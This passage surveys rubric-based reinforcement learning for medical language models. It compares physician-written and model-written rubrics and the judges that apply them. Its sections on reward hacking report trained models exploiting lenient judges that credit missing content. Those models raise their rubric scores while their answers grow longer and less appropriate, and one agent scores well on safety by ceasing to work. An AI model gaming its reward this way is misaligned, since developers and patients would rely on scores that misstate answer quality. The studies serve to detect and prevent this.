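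The work involved 111 physicians, cost about \$15,000 and took 632 hours, or 5.4 minutes per question. Each question went through an average of 1.34 rounds with two physicians in each, so a physician had about two minutes at most to read a question, two answers and a list of criteria. This is fast for a document meant to hold a model to medical standards.

Training on a rubric needs a judge, in this case the language model Qwen3-32B, which checks an answer against each criterion. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

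$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. For each question, the model being trained generated eight answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

Lyu and colleagues tested the result mainly on HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own physician-written criteria. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the answer's score is the share of available points it earns. The table shows results for a model with 4 billion parameters. The last two columns come from LLMEval-Med, a test based on health records and scenarios written by experts.

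| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | Hard questions | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Drafted by GPT-5.1 | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Revised by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Built from principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Built from principles, more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

The "principles" are 119 general statements the team distilled from the revised rubrics. For example, when only an examination or test could settle the matter, the answer should make that clear and avoid a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 turned the relevant principles into criteria for the original questions and then for 16,872 more, without a physician checking each one.

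On the hard questions, scores rose 16.0 points with the draft rubrics and 17.7 with the rubrics physicians had revised. The revisions made more difference on HealthBench as a whole, adding 4.1 points. Lyu and colleagues say the revisions made safety-critical behaviour such as triage more consistent, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower with the revised rubrics than with the drafts. The team gives no margins of error, so this difference may be noise.

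The drafts also contained some medical judgement, because GPT-5.1 wrote them to explain the physicians' choices. The main comparison includes no model trained directly on those choices, by DPO or with a reward model, so it shows that rubrics can improve HealthBench scores but not that they use physicians' preferences better than ordinary preference training. A score of 22.9 on the hard questions isn't a failure rate, since a model could lose points for anything from omitting a pleasantry to missing an emergency.

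In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) wrote the rubrics without physicians. Three language models independently proposed criteria, and the researchers kept only those that all three had proposed. Starting from a similar 4-billion-parameter model, they raised the score on HealthBench's hard questions from 6.3 to 39.0, above Lyu and colleagues' 27.2. The training methods also differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that physicians are unnecessary, but it suggests that a high HealthBench score is weak evidence that a physician has influenced the model.

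### Rules, principles and preferences together

Simpler methods preceded rubrics written for single questions. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a fixed list of written principles to guide training on every prompt. Other developers reward a model for following a rule that a program can check.

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) compared such a rule with a rubric for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The rule gave a reward of 1 if the agent refused a harmful request without using a tool, used only safe tools for a sensitive request, or used any tool for a harmless one. The rubric separately scored the agent's choice of tools, its inputs to them, its final reply and its helpfulness. Programs checked nearly all of the rubric's criteria, and breaking one marked non-negotiable brought a penalty for the whole category.

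The team also trained a model with DPO, using the rubric to pick the best and worst of 12 sampled attempts as the preferred and rejected outputs. The results for an 8-billion-parameter model follow.

| Training | Average risk score (lower is better) | Tool-use accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| DPO on rubric-ranked pairs | 37.6 | 60.7 |
| Rule | 24.2 | 80.8 |
| Rubric | 15.9 | 79.5 |

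The rubric worked best here, but its lead over the rule shrank to 1.6 points on a 14-billion-parameter model, where one type of attack still succeeded 78% of the time. DPO had the lowest risk score on that model, 11.8, because the model had practically stopped working, with a tool-use accuracy of 0.2%. Since a broken agent can score as well on safety as a careful one, a safety score always needs a measure of usefulness beside it.

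Developers now tend to combine these signals with preferences. OpenAI's 2025 account of the sycophantic update describes rewards for correctness and safety alongside users' approval. *ClinAlign* derives the criteria from preferences. When all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, Zhu and colleagues break the tie by having a language model compare the answers in pairs. They count a verdict only if it stays the same when the two answers are swapped. This raised the score on HealthBench's hard questions from 36.4 to 39.0 and the score on an instruction-following test from 44.4 to 74.7, though the untrained model had scored 87.3 on the latter.

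### Judges that credit missing content

A rubric reward is still a learned system's estimate of quality, so a model can over-optimise it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the answers against the same criteria. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92.1%.

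At regular intervals, the team calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

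Both judges wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required statement, or covered the right topic without making the required point. In medicine, an answer that mentions kidney disease could therefore get credit for a dose adjustment it never gives.

The judge in *ClinAlign* matched GPT-4.1's verdicts 87.6% of the time, which would place it between these two judges if the comparisons were equivalent. Lyu and colleagues usually stopped training within 20 steps, when performance levelled off, and this may have limited the damage. But with batches of 64, 20 steps cover at most 1,280 questions, so those runs may not have used most of the physicians' rubrics.

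*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion, deleting everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges still gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, so removing the required content made surprisingly little difference. If some of the deletions were incomplete, the true error rates are lower, but probably still high.

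In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Training compares the eight answers to each question with one another, so a mistake like this can make the model more likely to give an answer that it should learn to give less often.

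In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The response is credited with the lowest of the three. A small separate model must also answer factual questions using only the response, as a check independent of the judge. Between training stages, language models reword ambiguous criteria and give more weight to those that the model being trained often fails.

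The full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy score on HealthBench's hard questions to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary rubric training. Leaving out the checks for content and evidence lowered the score by 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small may not be reliable.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write them without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. A developer can therefore find the peak without a panel, though this doesn't fix the judge's errors.

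### Good scores and worse answers

A better judge doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model trained with the strong medical judge to its untrained version. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it couldn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

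The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to correctness or to things it should avoid. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. The instructions for drafting *ClinAlign*'s rubrics likewise specified criteria in "positive, additive form". Zhu and colleagues' judge reduces this problem by giving −1 for a wrong statement about a criterion and 0 for a missing one, whereas most rubrics treat the two alike.

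*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the damage to the way training adds up the criteria. Suppose a rubric for a feverish baby has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the parents to take the baby to hospital. An answer that includes this advice and meets four other criteria scores 0.5. One that omits it but meets seven others scores 0.7. Points for advice about fluids and thermometers make up for the missing referral, just as safe answers make up for harmful ones under a limit on average harm.

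The paper's experiments used HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is the ordinary HealthBench score. "Appropriateness" uses a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
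| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, answers limited to half the length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the sum raised the score that researchers usually report but halved the score that better reflects the decision a patient needs. Answers became four times as long. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. Two other models, judging without a rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

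In the proposed method, ProRubric, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its weight only if every criterion in it is met. In the example, suppose one group contains the five criteria that the first answer meets, including the referral, and the other contains the remaining five. The first answer still scores 0.5. The second answer now scores zero if it meets four criteria in the first group and three in the second, because it completes neither. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Similarly, leaving the road reduces NAVSIM's whole driving score to zero.

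Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the criteria, which is good evidence that summing credit caused part of the loss. But even the full method left the model 17 points below its starting score. Credit still adds up across groups, and answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The untrained model's high score partly reflects caution, since its short answers meet few of the ordinary criteria.

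A simpler method, training a model only to imitate example answers, did better on this measure. That model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, with coverage of about 35, though its score on a medical exam fell by nearly 6 points. Lyu and colleagues had turned to rubrics after a pilot in which imitation brought no lasting gain on new HealthBench questions, so the two studies disagree about the value of imitation. The pilot used different example answers, however. Lyu and colleagues also didn't report scores on the physicians' agreed criteria, so their model's appropriateness could have declined similarly despite its gains on HealthBench.

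Language models did nearly all the judging in these experiments. On single criteria, the panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but physicians might still disagree with its overall preferences. The size of the decline is therefore less certain than its direction.

### Whose judgement the criteria contain

Writing criteria can remove some of the annotators' biases. A physician may favour an answer because it has bold headings, but is unlikely to write "uses bold headings" as a medical requirement. Other biases then come from whoever writes the rubric. When the physicians in *ClinAlign* split two to one, GPT-5.1 drafted reasons for the majority's choice, and the minority's reasons were left out unless a reviewer restored them. The reviewers had little time and saw the model's explanation before writing their own, so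 they may have accepted plausible reasons that weren't really theirs.

Language models can also overlook hazards when they write criteria. Zhu and colleagues required three models to agree, which removes odd ideas that come from only one model, and two medical experts rated the resulting criteria as more clinically relevant than a single model's. But this requirement also removes any hazard that only one model identified, and an error that all three share can remain. Fan and Yoon's method reworded or relabelled 45.2% of HealthBench's physician-written criteria during training. Another model had to confirm that each revision kept the original meaning, but the rubric that trained the final model was no longer entirely the physicians' own.

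Some expertise, such as a pilot's sense of good handling, is never written down. Experts can express it through pairwise choices without having to explain it, but a rubric leaves it out. Developers could look for such gaps by scoring new pairs of answers with the finished rubrics and checking whether the higher score goes to the answer physicians chose. Where it doesn't, either the physicians have made a mistake or the rubric lacks something they noticed. Lyu and colleagues don't report such a test, although they had the physicians' choices to run it. Zhu and colleagues' tie-breaking judge partly allows for unwritten standards, because it may count a clear medical error that no criterion mentions.

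The best argument for written criteria is that people can inspect and correct them. Mahmoud and colleagues found the imbalance between required and forbidden content by sorting 12,956 criteria into types, which they could do only because the criteria were in plain language. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also identifies the faulty incentives before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

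Developers can run the same editing test on an ordinary reward model, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for flattery and jargon, but a rubric is easier to correct. A physician who sees that needless tests aren't penalized can add a sentence forbidding them, and colleagues can dispute the wording. With failure clauses in the rubric, the same needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. Correcting a conventional reward model would take new preference pairs and another round of training, and it still might not learn the intended rule. The physician's sentence works only if the judge applies it correctly, and the deletion test gives reason to check that separately.
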